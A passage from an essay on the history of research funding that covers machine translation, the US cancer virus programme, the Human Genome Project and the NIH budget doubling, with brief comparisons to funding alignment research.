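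The organisers of a yearly translation competition have reflected this change in their report titles, listed in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026). They described language models as "not quite there yet" in 2023 and translation as "not solved yet" in 2024, and their 2025 title was "Time to stop evaluating on easy test sets". Human judges still decide the official ranking, just as Carroll's experiment relied on human judges. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns that automatic scores may favour systems that produce several translations and use a similar score to pick one.

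### The wrong basic research

Early funding did not produce useful automatic translation, and more would probably have failed too, because the field needed much faster computers and its sponsors could do little to speed up their development. ALPAC found that spending on language research had contributed only a little to improving computer hardware, because the computer industry paid for most of that work itself.

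Shifting the funding to basic research did not produce a method either. The committee included linguists and former translation researchers, and its choice was sensible given what they knew. Translators need to understand sentences, so a theory of grammar and meaning seemed to be what was missing. But the method came mainly from speech recognition and information theory. Eugene Charniak, who received the lifetime achievement award in computational linguistics in 2011, said that he and many others had followed a "false track" in basing the subject on logic, Brown University (2011) reported. Machine learning later superseded much early AI safety theory in a similar way.

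A funder who accepts that basic research should come first still has to choose which research to pay for, and the experts may agree on the wrong subject. ALPAC listed statistics as one of several research topics. Funders could have hedged by collecting large amounts of translated text, which both linguists and statisticians could have used. At half a cent a word, the higher of Bar-Hillel's two estimates for Russian, typing 100 million words onto punched cards would have cost $500,000, about a fortieth of what the agencies spent. The computers of 1960 could have done little with so much text, but later ones could have used it.

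## The war on cancer and the search for cancer viruses

In December 1969, a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to President Nixon said he could cure cancer. It quoted Sidney Farber, a doctor who had produced remissions in children with acute leukaemia. Farber thought a cure was close and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had just put a man on the Moon. The philanthropist Mary Lasker had founded the committee behind the advertisement, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*. She had lobbied for cancer research since the 1940s, and the budget of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) had grown from $1.75 million in 1946 to $110 million in 1961.

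Lasker now wanted a separate cancer agency modelled on NASA. A Senate panel, most of whose members she had chosen, recommended one in December 1970. *Time* put the proposed budget at $6 billion over ten years. Rettig (1977) explains in *Cancer Crusade* that the panel admitted scientists did not fully understand cancer but argued that the discoveries of the 1960s had opened up far more promising research than ever before. In January 1971, Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million and called for the kind of effort "that split the atom and took man to the moon".

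Sol Spiegelman, who directed cancer research at Columbia University, replied that trying to cure cancer at that point would be like trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws (of motion, according to *Time*, or of gravity, according to the National Library of Medicine). Engineers could plan a Moon landing because they could calculate a rocket's path in advance. Cancer researchers in 1971 did not know whether most human cancers came from viruses, chemicals or something else, so they had no reliable list of routes to a cure.

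Spiegelman was right about the science, but his objection was only a reason not to promise a cure, and research could still be worth funding. He was working under an $800,000 contract from the NCI's virus programme himself. Benno Schmidt, the banker who chaired the Senate panel, later said its members had known that basic research had to come first (Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*). If so, the two sides disagreed less about how much was known than about what to tell the public and who should control the money.

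### What the National Cancer Act changed

The Senate passed its bill by 79 votes to 1, and the House passed its own by 350 to 5. Nixon signed the compromise, the National Cancer Act, on 23 December 1971. The NCI stayed inside the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, but the president would appoint its director, and it would send its budget requests directly to the White House.

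The Act made $1.59 billion available over three years. According to The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer policy, the NCI's budget rose from $181 million in 1969 to $378 million in 1972, and passed $800 million by 1976. From 1972 to 1976, the budget more than doubled while consumer prices rose by a little over a third. The National Library of Medicine's description of spending under the Act as barely keeping up with inflation in the 1970s does not fit those early years.

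The Act also gave the NCI more freedom to use contracts. With a grant, a scientist proposes a project and other scientists judge it against competing proposals. With a contract, the government decides what work it wants and pays someone to do it. Contracts suit a funder who knows what to order. Whether the NCI knew enough about cancer to do this was much the same question that Spiegelman had raised. The institute had been using contracts since 1964 in a programme to find viruses that cause human cancer.

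### The case for a virus

In 1911 Peyton Rous of the Rockefeller Institute ground up a tumour from a hen and filtered out anything as large as a bacterium. The remaining liquid gave other chickens the same cancer. Few researchers took this as a clue to human cancer, because people do not seem to catch cancer from one another.

Interest revived in 1953, when other scientists confirmed Ludwik Gross's discovery that a virus could cause leukaemia in mice. Sarah Stewart and Bernice Eddy then isolated a mouse virus that produced 23 types of tumour in hamsters. By 1971 researchers knew of more than 100 viruses that caused cancer in animals. Viruses seemed likely to cause some human cancers too, and the polio vaccine suggested that vaccines might prevent them. Salk, Sabin and Enders were among the fifteen experts invited to a 1958 meeting on viruses and human cancer, according to *An Administrative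 History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* by Carl Baker, who helped to plan the virus programme and directed the NCI from 1969 to 1972.

The argument that research on animal cancer viruses would lead to a human vaccine had several weaknesses. Even if human cancer viruses existed, they might cause only a few rare cancers. A virus found in a tumour might be living there without having caused it. A vaccine might also be useless against a virus that people carried from birth. Chickens infected in the egg were already known to make no antibodies against their leukaemia virus.

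Robin Scheffler, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a history of the search called *A Contagious Cause* (2019). He told the Cancer History Project that he had looked for a discovery or scientific agreement that persuaded the government to spend so much, and found none. He compares the programme to "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there".

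Baker told the doubters that cancer killed too many people for the NCI to wait. At meetings he would count how many had died of it in the past few minutes. He argued that the NCI should therefore prepare every stage at once, from finding a virus to mass-producing a vaccine. Groves had built factories on similar reasoning, but his physicists were at least 95 per cent sure that uranium-235 would explode.

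### Planning a discovery

In 1962 the NCI set up a Human Cancer Virus Task Force, which it expected to finish within about three to five years. Ray Bryan, an NCI virologist, set out the scientific problem in four steps in 1963:

1. Detect a candidate virus in human tissue.
2. Grow it in the laboratory.
3. Prove that it can cause tumours.
4. Show that it causes cancer in people.

For human leukaemia, researchers had not completed the first step. Electron microscopes showed virus-like particles in the blood of about a third of 51 patients, but researchers could not tell from pictures alone what the particles were or did. Bryan wrote that if a substantial effort failed for a few years, the NCI should reconsider its approach, though failure would not prove that there was no virus.

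Congress then provided a special $10 million. Kenneth Endicott, the NCI's director, asked Baker and the planner Louis Carrese how to spend it. With the virologist Frank Rauscher, they planned the programme in three weeks. They based their method, which they called the "convergence technique", on the systems planning used for weapons and spaceflight. Their chart divided the work into phases leading to the control of cancer, and showed the tasks, their order and the decision points. The NCI then awarded contracts for the tasks. The programme began in 1964 as the Special Virus Leukemia Program and became the Special Virus Cancer Program in 1969.

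This kind of planning was well suited to providing supplies. Many laboratories were working with contaminated or mislabelled cells, so they could not trust each other's results. The NCI paid for banks of tested cells, standard antibodies, virus-free animals and large stocks of virus. Researchers would need these whichever virus turned out to matter, and few laboratories could have afforded to make them alone.

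This kind of planning was much less suited to discovery. A planner can draw a box on a chart for isolating a human cancer virus, but cannot say how long that will take or whether it is possible. Engineers on a rocket project can usually estimate both for the steps in their plan. The cancer planners had put the work in a logical order, but they had no method for the step that everything else depended on.

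The NCI's drug programme, whose use of contracts the virus programme had adopted, did not have this difficulty. Researchers could test a chemical on a tumour without understanding either, but they had to find a virus before they could test a vaccine against it. The drug programme tested thousands of chemicals against cancer, under the unofficial motto "Nothing too stupid to test". By 1971 it had cost about $330 million and had missed many of the more useful drugs, but by the 1980s scientists had found about thirty that worked against human cancers.

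### Three viruses in six months

Wade (1971) examined the programme in *Special Virus Cancer Program*, which *Science* published the day after Nixon signed the Act. The programme's budget had reached $36 million in fiscal 1971 and was due to rise to $49 million. The programme appeared close to its goal, because contractors had announced three possible human cancer viruses since July.

None of the three claims was secure. A Houston group with a $600,000 contract had reported one virus, but rival laboratories in the programme soon decided that it was a mouse virus that had contaminated the cells. Later tests made this less certain. Scientists in Los Angeles found theirs after growing human cancer cells in cats, and their rivals called it a cat virus. A team at Georgetown University announced its own virus in direct reaction to the Los Angeles claim. The Los Angeles and Georgetown teams both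 announced their viruses before publishing their evidence.

Wade traced some of the trouble to the way the programme chose its contractors. Three officials, Robert Huebner, George Todaro and Robert Manaker, each controlled at least as much money as the $6 million that the NIH's whole virology review panel gave out. A panel reviewed the contracts in each part of the programme. Huebner's panel had nine members:

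| Members of Huebner's panel | Number |
|---|---|
| Scientists with contracts from Huebner, worth $1.34 million in total | 5 |
| Scientist with an $800,000 contract from Manaker | 1 |
| NCI staff | 2 |
| Scientist with neither tie | 1 |

Members of one panel told Wade that they had to give written reasons for voting against a contract, but not for voting in favour, and that abstentions counted with the majority. They often received the papers on the morning of the meeting.

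Nearly all the critics Wade cited were anonymous, and many were competing for grants that they thought the contracts were crowding out. But many said they feared losing funds if they spoke openly, which is a bad sign in a field that depends on criticism to tell good work from bad. One virologist close to the programme thought that NIH leaders had tried so hard to persuade Congress everything was ready that they could no longer take a long-term view.

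### The Zinder report

In 1973 the National Cancer Advisory Board, which oversaw the NCI, asked nine scientists under the molecular biologist Norton Zinder to review the programme. They included Wallace Rowe, the only member of Huebner's panel without a tie to the programme. The committee reported in March 1974, and The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* summarised its findings.

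In one year, the programme had distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, an average of about $320,000 each. The NCI's ordinary virology grants came to $7 million for about 100 projects, an average of about $70,000. The committee objected that one programme held so much of the money for cancer virology but supported only a small part of the scientific community.

The committee found that reviewers generally held well-funded contracts themselves, and that new reviewers tended to get them. Until June 1973, contractors had often sat on the committees that reviewed their own work. Contract renewal was "almost automatic", which the committee thought partly explained why some of the research was poor. It also found that the programme's targets had become "fuzzy" since 1964 while its funds kept growing, so the programme seemed to have become "an end in itself".

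This is a different failure from backing the wrong idea. In 1963 Bryan had described the result that should make the NCI reconsider, and the planners had put decision points on their chart, so on paper the programme was a staged commitment. But decision points have little effect if the funder renews nearly every contract and the people who judge progress depend on the same budget. A vaguer target also makes it harder to show that the work has failed.

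The committee wanted the NCI to phase out all existing contracts over three years and let anyone compete for the money. It recommended that outsiders hold a majority on every review panel, and that the programme share its materials with any qualified scientist, because good researchers without contracts had been unable to get them.

The committee considered the amount spent on virology appropriate and the case for studying viruses in human cancer "well founded". It added that most scientists thought viruses probably caused some human cancers. Scheffler found that there was no such agreement when the programme began, so opinion may have shifted in the meantime, partly because of work the programme had funded.

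### The programme's defence

John Moloney, who ran the programme, directed a reply that the Cancer History Project has reprinted. According to the reply, the 131 contracts supported 2,290 people, including about 600 professionals and 230 trainees, and had led to 1,183 publications in one year. Fourteen reviewers voted on each contract by secret ballot. The law required contracts for work the government specified, and the programme added to ordinary grants instead of replacing them. Moloney promised a new review committee with a majority of scientists from outside the NIH at every meeting.

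The point about the law is fair, and the figures show that the programme supported much more than its 131 contracts might suggest. But a count of publications is weak evidence of progress towards a vaccine, and voters still have an interest in the result when the ballot is secret.

The reply also denied that the programme had ever expected a quick solution. The documents that Baker reprints make this hard to accept. Endicott's 1962 invitation to the Task Force, which Baker drafted, asked members to work on problems they could expect to solve in a relatively short time. Optimism outlasted the Zinder report. In February 1975 the NCI was "convinced" that it had isolated a human cancer virus, according to a headline in The Cancer Letter's *NCI To Slow New Center Development To Assure Funding For Existing Commitments* (1975). The institute planned to pay to produce the virus while other laboratories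 were still trying to confirm the finding. In July the newsletter reported that trials of cancer vaccines were three to four years away.

The claim did not last, and the government closed the programme in 1978 without a vaccine.

### Right about viruses, wrong about which ones

Viruses do cause some human cancers, and vaccines now prevent infection with two of these viruses. The table shows four important examples. Retroviruses carry their genes as RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and copy them into the DNA of the cells they infect.

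| Virus | Type | Cancer | Main evidence | Vaccine in general use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein–Barr virus | DNA virus | Burkitt's lymphoma | Tumour samples flown from Africa to London, by 1964 | No |
| Hepatitis B | DNA virus | Liver cancer | Studies of infected people in Taiwan, late 1970s | Yes |
| HTLV-1 | Retrovirus | A rare adult leukaemia | Cells from patients, studied at the NCI, 1980 | No |
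| Human papillomavirus | DNA virus | Cervical cancer | Tumour samples studied in Germany, 1983 | Yes |

The programme had begun largely because of the first of these, and it supported further work on Epstein–Barr virus. But Huebner and Todaro put much of their effort into retroviruses, which caused leukaemia in mice and chickens. Contractors had also tested cancer patients for signs of the DNA viruses that caused tumours in hamsters, and found nothing. One participant's memoir, *Steve Oroszlan*, describes how a group moved to retroviruses after its survey came out negative. The move was a sensible response to the evidence, but the contractors had ruled out adenoviruses, and the two viruses that led to vaccines belonged to other families.

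Waiting for basic research could also be a mistake, as a meeting in 1978 shows. Baruch Blumberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering hepatitis B, thought a vaccine against it might prevent liver cancer. David Baltimore, who had won one for his work on retroviruses, first wanted to understand how the infection caused cancer. Blumberg replied that people often developed vaccines without knowing how a virus caused disease. By Scheffler's account, Baltimore ended the argument by saying that preventing liver cancer in Africa would not meet their duty to deal with cancer in the United States.

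Blumberg was right, and a hepatitis B vaccine followed shortly afterwards. Scheffler counts it among the most valuable vaccines against cancer. Spiegelman's objection therefore applies to cancer as a whole but not to every cancer. For liver cancer, researchers needed to know which infection to prevent, and they could learn that by tracking the health of infected people, without first finding any biological laws.

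### How much credit for the by-products?

The programme's defenders point mainly to what it produced along the way. Baker credits it with laying the groundwork for molecular biology, biotechnology and the discovery of the virus that causes AIDS. He quotes James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who in 1982 called the idea that the programme had failed an "unfair public misconception". Baker had planned the programme and so had reason to think well of it, but independent historians also make part of this case.

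It is strongest for oncogenes, genes that can help to cause cancer when they are damaged or too active. In 1969 Huebner and Todaro proposed that people inherit such genes from viruses that infected their distant ancestors, and that radiation or chemicals can switch them on. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus then studied the gene that makes Rous's chicken virus cause cancer. In 1976 their group reported that healthy birds had a version of this gene, which the virus had picked up from birds. In the early 1980s other groups found that changing a single letter of DNA could turn a normal human gene into one that causes cancer.

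These results undermined the idea that had justified the programme. Most cancers arise from changes to a person's own genes, which no vaccine against a virus could prevent. *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) argues that the programme led directly to this change of view, because its planners had built the laboratories, materials and theories that made it possible. *Cancer Genes* (Vogt, 2026) similarly credits the tools of chicken virus research with the discovery of oncogenes, several of which became targets for successful drugs. One of these drugs, imatinib, blocks the product of an oncogene and can control a form of leukaemia for years. Doctors began using it around the end of the 1990s, about twenty years after the programme closed.

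But tumour virus research extended beyond the programme. In 1970 Baltimore and Howard Temin separately discovered reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that retroviruses use to copy RNA into DNA. Neither had programme money at the time, though the programme had supplied Baltimore with virus. It later provided $4.5 million worth of virus to other scientists studying the enzyme. Tumour viruses also contributed to the invention of gene cloning, but when Paul Berg proposed a way to join pieces of DNA in 1970, he applied for funding from a charity, the American Cancer Society (*Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). The programme can be credited with helping both advances, but not with making them possible.

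The search for cancer viruses has a better claim to have prepared scientists for AIDS. Robert Gallo of the NCI began looking for human retroviruses in about 1970. Academic scientists did not consider the idea acceptable then, he recalls in a statement published by Goethe University Frankfurt. His group found HTLV-1 ten years later, so when AIDS appeared in 1981, some laboratories already knew how to grow and recognise a human retrovirus. The French scientists who discovered HIV could draw on research in the same field. Ordinary reviewers might well have refused to pay for such an unpopular search. But nobody planned this benefit, and the research would have helped far less if another kind of virus had caused the new epidemic.

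Abir-Am (2020), in *Robin W. Scheffler, A Contagious Cause*, finds that Scheffler's defence of the programme rests mainly on oncogenes, and that his book only alludes to its claims about AIDS and the Human Genome Project. In her view, the oncogene work helped molecular biology more clearly than it helped medicine. She also points out that the programme's funding came at the expense of other approaches, such as better clinical treatment and research on environmental causes.

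The by-products justify the programme only if the same money would otherwise have achieved less. One insider told Wade that grants could have paid for all the contract work at a sixth to a tenth of the cost. On that estimate, the $42 million bought about $4–7 million of research. But Huebner claimed that the programme sped up discoveries 10 to 20 times. Neither showed how he arrived at his figure.

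Contracts were probably needed for supplies. One gram of a viral protein that Huebner's laboratories studied cost about $1 million, and even critics doubted that a grant would have paid for it. Zinder's committee agreed that much of the testing and development was "absolutely necessary" but could never have competed for grants. The committee saw no such need for contracts in ordinary laboratory research, and open competition would probably have paid for better work there.

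It is also unclear whether the money would have gone to other research. Congress had provided the first $10 million for cancer viruses. If it would not have voted the same sum for basic biology, the promise of a vaccine brought in money that molecular biologists could not have raised by describing their work honestly. Scheffler thinks the discoveries linking retroviruses to the genetics of cancer would otherwise have taken quite a while longer. That seems likely, but a funder who relies on this argument is funding something other than what it promises. By 1978 critics were calling the war on cancer a "medical Vietnam", and Lasker had lost much of her influence.

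### Cancer deaths since 1971

*Time* expected about 335,000 Americans to die of cancer in 1971. More than 600,000 now die of it each year. Most of the increase is due to a larger and older population, so statisticians compare age-adjusted death rates. According to the American Cancer Society's figures, the age-adjusted rate kept rising for twenty years after the National Cancer Act, peaked in 1991 and has since fallen by about a third.

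The society attributes the fall to less smoking, earlier detection of some cancers and better treatment. Goddard and colleagues at the NCI (2024) modelled five common cancers (breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate) and estimated that prevention, screening and treatment averted about 5.9 million American deaths from them between 1975 and 2020. Prevention and screening account for about 80 per cent of that total, and less smoking alone for more than half. Treatment contributed most in breast cancer, where it accounts for about three quarters of the deaths averted.

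Research begun under the Act contributed to some of the newer treatments. Memorial Sloan Kettering reports that doctors can now cure more than half of patients whose melanoma has spread, a disease that used to be among the deadliest. This is largely due to drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. But these drugs arrived after 2010, when the cancer death rate had already been falling for nearly two decades.

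The largest single gain came from acting on a cause that scientists already knew in 1971. In November 1973 the National Cancer Advisory Board passed a resolution naming cigarettes as a prime factor in the rise of lung cancer, and asked the government to publicise it. The Cancer Letter reported, in the same issue as the Zinder report, that the White House had lost or overlooked the resolution.

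## The Human Genome Project, 1985–2003

Unlike the planners of the cancer virus programme, biologists who wanted to read the human genome knew what they were looking for and could estimate the cost. The genome is a person's complete DNA, about three billion units called bases, of four kinds written A, C, G and T. Biologists had known since the 1970s how to sequence DNA, which means working out the order of its bases.

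Frederick Sanger's group in Cambridge developed the most common method, in which an enzyme copies a stretch of DNA many times. The chemist adds a few altered bases that stop a copy from growing further. If the altered bases are A's, some copies stop at each A, so sorting the copies by length shows where the A's are. Three more reactions locate the other bases.

The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) estimated the cost of sequencing at $1 to $2 per base. A skilled worker could finish 50,000 to 100,000 bases a year. Even at the faster rate and the lower price, the whole genome would take 30,000 person-years and cost $3 billion. The longest stretch of human DNA that anyone had sequenced was 150,000 bases, or 0.005 per cent of the total.

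### The fear for ordinary grants

In 1985 Robert Sinsheimer, chancellor of the University of California, Santa Cruz, convened the first serious discussion of sequencing the human genome. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who led the project at its three main funders, wrote in *The Human Genome Project* (2003) that many scientists thought the idea crazy or premature. David Baltimore, the retrovirus researcher, estimated that the work would take 100 years. According to *Notes from a Revolution*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he would have been about right if the technology had stayed as it was in 1985. In 1986 the geneticist David Botstein warned colleagues against "mindless big science", and many agreed.

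Biologists' main fear was that the project would take money from ordinary grants. In *Challenges in the Early Years of the Human Genome Project*, Elke Jordan, who set up the NIH's genome office in 1988, recalls that so many letters of complaint arrived that her staff wrote a standard reply. Critics also pointed out that at most 5 per cent of the genome was thought to code for proteins, so most of the effort would go on DNA with no known use, and biologists would not know what to do with much of the rest.

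The National Research Council asked a committee to settle the matter. Its members included Botstein and James Watson, who later led the NIH's part of the project. The committee argued that by the time large-scale sequencing began, it would probably be cheaper to sequence everything than to pick out the genes first, and that a catalogue of genes would be useful long before anyone knew what most of them did. It largely accepted the critics' point about money, and insisted that the project use new funds rather than take any from existing research.

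The committee recommended that the government pay for better methods and small trials first, and delay large-scale human sequencing until instruments improved. It rejected building large sequencing centres at once because sequencing was too slow and expensive, and it rejected making no special effort because the full sequence might then never be completed. Its plan was to map the genome immediately, sequence smaller genomes such as those of yeast and a worm, and run trials of about a million bases each.

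### The plan of 1988

The National Research Council proposed spending $200 million a year for 15 years, about 3 per cent of what the government spent on biological research. It divided the time into three five-year periods. In each new period, laboratories would take on work five times as complex for the same money. Two such improvements would make sequencing 25 times cheaper, at about 4 to 8 cents a base. The council also wanted laboratories to be able to sequence a billion bases a year by 2000.

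Without these improvements, the budget would have fallen far short. The committee expected the project to employ about 1,200 people at first. If all of them had worked only on sequencing, at the best rate of 1988, the human genome alone would have taken 25 years.

The committee was therefore asking for $3 billion before the tools existed. But it thought that "the broad outlines of how they could be developed are clear", and it could list the slow steps that needed automating. This makes the project a case of late money, in which the main obstacle was cost.

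The NIH and the Department of Energy, which wanted the sequence for its research on radiation damage, formally began the project in October 1990. The project was a staged commitment in practice, but nobody could bind Congress to the later stages. Jordan describes each year's budget as "a nail-biter". In fiscal 1993 the project received about $171 million, although its planners thought it needed $219 million.

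### Maps, trials and a late start on sequencing

The first stage produced maps. A genetic map shows the order of markers, which are places where people's DNA often differs. Researchers work out the order from how often children inherit two markers together. The first complete human map, in 1987, had 403 markers. Researchers then switched to a kind of marker that was easier to test, and by 1994 had a map of 5,826. Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson write in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project* that the NIH then cut back its funding for genetic mapping and encouraged its researchers to move on to the next task.

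Sequencing was harder to speed up. Collins and Galas, in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1993), expected it to cost 50 cents a base by 1996 but still be too slow for the whole genome. They thought sequencing technology alone needed $100 million a year. Training capacity was also a limit. The project had planned to support 600 trainees a year, but universities could not train that many people across the disciplines involved.

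In 1994 John Sulston and Robert Waterston, whose laboratories in Britain and the United States were sequencing the worm, proposed to start on human DNA. The NIH had not expected to pay for such work for at least another two or three years, and it chose to fund a trial instead of a full programme. BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996) reports that six centres would share $18 million in the first year and $60 million over three years. They were to sequence about 3 per cent of the genome in the first two years, and the NIH would expand the work only if the trial succeeded.

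The table lists the project's annual US funding, from the Department of Energy's *Budget*, alongside the cost and progress of sequencing. The 1999 cost is an estimate by Eric Lander of the Whitehead Institute, from California Healthline's *HUMAN GENOME*, and the 1999 total comes from Nextgov's *Crunching through the human genome* (2000). The costs are only roughly comparable because laboratories did not all count the same things.

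| Fiscal year | US funding | Cost per base | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $28 million | $1–2 | About 2 million human bases in the main public database |
| 1998 | $304 million | About $0.50 | About 180 million human bases, or 6% |
| 1999 | $316 million | About $0.20 | 442 million human bases, or 15%, by the end of the calendar year |
| 2003 | $437 million | Under $0.09 | About 2.85 billion human bases |

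By September 1998 the United States had spent about $1.9 billion on the project, nearly half of what it would spend by the end of fiscal 2003, but laboratories had finished only 6 per cent of the human sequence. Much of the money had gone into making maps, sequencing smaller genomes, developing new methods and training people while the human sequencing waited for better tools. Anyone who judged the project in 1998 by the share of the genome completed would have thought it a failure.

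### Two ways to put a genome together

In May 1998 a new company, Celera Genomics, announced that it would sequence the genome by 2001 and sell access to it. The public project was aiming for 2005. Both used Sanger's method, which then gave useful readings of about 500 bases, but they planned to join the readings in different ways.

To sequence a longer stretch of DNA, biologists use shotgun sequencing. They break many copies of the stretch at random, read the fragments and use a computer to join those that overlap. The method works badly where DNA repeats itself. If two distant parts of the genome contain the same passage of several thousand bases, a 500-base reading from the middle of that passage could belong to either, so the computer may leave a gap or join two parts that are not neighbours.

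The public project reduced this problem by dividing the genome first. Scientists cut it into pieces of roughly 150,000 bases, grew copies of each piece in bacteria and used maps to find where it belonged. Then they broke up each piece and sequenced it separately. If the average base has to be read six times, each piece needs about 1,800 readings. Working on one piece at a time also means that a passage cannot be confused with copies of it elsewhere in the genome.

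Celera planned to break up the whole genome at once, so at the same level of repetition, its computers would have to fit together 36 million readings. But skipping most of the mapping gave the company an advantage, because the public project's mappers were already struggling to supply enough pieces to sequence. In 1988 the National Research Council had ruled out starting with random fragments because they would leave millions of gaps. Other scientists had since used the method on a bacterium, but its genome was more than a thousand times smaller than the human one.

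The choice also affected who could use the result. The public laboratories had agreed in 1996 to release their sequences within 24 hours, so Celera could use their data, but they could not freely use Celera's. If the public project had given up, scientists might have had to pay for the only human sequence.

The project's leaders first compared the two strategies by having each centre sequence a region both ways in the summer of 1998. Biologists who tried the results found a rough draft useful, though less so than a finished sequence. In October the project announced that it would produce a draft by 2001 and a finished sequence by 2003, two years earlier than planned. In February 1999, Francis Collins, who directed the NIH's part, proposed moving the draft's deadline up to the spring of 2000.

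This required about ten times the output within a few months. Collins and colleagues write that earlier attempts to more than double or triple production in a year had nearly always failed. The centres relied on new capillary machines, developed with help from the project's grants. Older machines sorted DNA in a flat slab of gel that someone had to prepare and load. The new ones drew it through very thin tubes and read coloured dyes with a laser, so they needed much less labour. They worked poorly for the first few months, but by January 2000 twenty centres were together reading 1,000 bases a second, about as many as the best laboratories had read in a day in the mid-1980s.

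The public project and Celera announced their drafts together in June 2000. Competition almost certainly brought the date forward, since the public project changed its timetable within five months of Celera announcing its own effort. But competition cannot explain the whole increase in speed. Sulston, Waterston and Lander had been asking for a faster programme since the mid-1990s, and neither side could have moved so quickly without the new machines.

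### Counting finished bases

The public project could expand this quickly partly because its managers could tell which laboratories were doing well. They measured progress in finished bases, and sequence counted as finished if it had no more than one error in 10,000 bases. They also knew the total number of bases, so a laboratory that had finished 30 million had done 1 per cent of the work, whichever part of the genome it had chosen.

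Guyer and colleagues recall that during the trials the laboratories counted completed sequence in many different ways, so the NIH had to design a standard report. In one exercise, two centres checked randomly chosen sequences from each of the others. A laboratory therefore did not have to rely on its reputation, and its rivals could not easily dismiss good work.

Managers then tied funding to results. In March 1999 the NIH concentrated its funding for large-scale sequencing on three centres, down from eight. It made numerical targets a condition of each award and counted only publicly released data. It could cut funding for a centre that fell behind or increase it for one that did unusually well. The NIH's sequencing budget grew from $23 million in 1996 to $199 million in 2002, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

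The cancer virus programme, which renewed its contracts almost automatically, had no comparable measure. The genome project's advisers had also worried about automatic renewal, and at first some resisted funding large centres because they would be hard to close. Even with a good measure, closing a centre was hard, but managers could give a reason that other scientists could check. Alignment researchers still have no agreed measure like this.

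Measurement was so useful here partly because the work was easy to divide. One laboratory could sequence chromosome 7 while another worked on chromosome 22, and neither had to wait for an idea from the other. Developing the instruments depended much more on steps that had to be done one after another, and the 1988 plan put its early effort there.

### The sequence and the cures

In April 2003 the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) (2003), the NIH institute that Collins led, announced that the project had met all its goals early and for substantially less than the original estimates. The technical claim is sound, since the published sequence had 341 gaps and about one error in 100,000 bases, a tenth of the error rate the standard allowed. The final cost of under 9 cents a base was close to what the 1988 plan implied.

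The goal left out some of the hardest DNA. It covered the part of the genome that contains nearly all the genes, and the sequence made up just over 90 per cent of the genome, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. The rest was mostly repetitive DNA that the technology of the time could not handle. The saving was also modest. US funding from fiscal 1991 to 2002 came to $3.2 billion, or about $2.7 billion in 1991 prices, compared with the planned $3 billion. That excludes what Britain and other countries paid.

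The promised medical benefits took longer. In 1988 the National Research Council wrote that detailed maps "should quickly lead to major human health benefits", and named cystic fibrosis among the diseases they would help with. Researchers found the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989, but the first drug to act on the faulty protein it produces did not reach patients until 2012. Researchers knew from the gene what had gone wrong, but they still had to find a chemical that could correct it. Five years after the drafts were published, the geneticist Maynard Olson, another member of the 1988 committee, felt "more impatient than celebratory", McElheny reported in *The Scientist*.

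The project's single reference sequence was also not enough to find the genes behind common diseases such as heart disease and diabetes. Many genes each contribute a little to these diseases, so researchers need to compare the DNA of thousands of people. By Wetterstrand and LoTempio's figures, sequencing a genome still cost about $54 million in March 2003. The cost fell to $3 million by January 2008 and to about $560 by May 2022.

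The prices from 2008 onward are for sequencing a person's DNA when a reference genome already exists to show where each short reading belongs. They also leave out the cost of developing the technology. If the government had waited for those lower prices, it would still have had to pay for the first genome.

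## Doubling the US medical research budget, 1998–2003

Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003. Its target was the size of the budget itself, and the money was for medical research in general. Congress had no goal comparable to that of the genome project, whose managers knew how many bases they had to sequence.

Most medical researchers already had working methods, such as cloning genes, growing human cells and running clinical trials, so the doubling can't show whether money makes up for a missing method. It is a better test of how fast a field can grow, which also matters to a donor who wants to multiply a small field's funding.

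The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). The last column adjusts for changes in the prices biomedical researchers pay for staff, supplies and equipment.

| Fiscal year | Budget | Change from previous year | Purchasing power in 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $13.7bn | +7.3% | $29.9bn |
| 1999 | $15.6bn | +14.3% | $33.1bn |
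| 2000 | $17.8bn | +14.1% | $36.5bn |
| 2001 | $20.5bn | +14.7% | $40.5bn |
| 2002 | $23.3bn | +14.0% | $44.6bn |
| 2003 | $27.2bn | +16.5% | $50.2bn |
| 2004 | $28.0bn | +3.2% | $50.0bn |
| 2005 | $28.6bn | +2.0% | $49.1bn |
| 2006 | $28.6bn | −0.1% | $46.8bn |
| 2007 | $29.2bn | +2.2% | $46.1bn |
| 2015 | $30.3bn | +0.6% | $39.0bn |
| 2023 | $47.7bn | +5.5% | $49.4bn |
| 2026 | $47.5bn | +1.0% | $45.1bn |

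The budget's purchasing power rose by about two thirds in five years. It then fell in most of the next twelve years because prices grew faster than the budget.

### Twice the money, the same odds

The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen looked for the doubling's effects in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a 2008 article in Issues in Science and Technology. American laboratories published more biomedical papers each year, but the number had already been growing before 1999 and did not grow much faster afterward. Between 1995 and 2005, biology and medicine's share of American scientific papers did not increase, although their share of the country's basic research budget did.

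Counting papers is a crude test. Some work that NIH funded in 2003 would have appeared after 2005, and one important paper may be worth more than a hundred ordinary ones. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that it is hard to tell whether slower growth would have produced more science, though they think the data suggest it would have.

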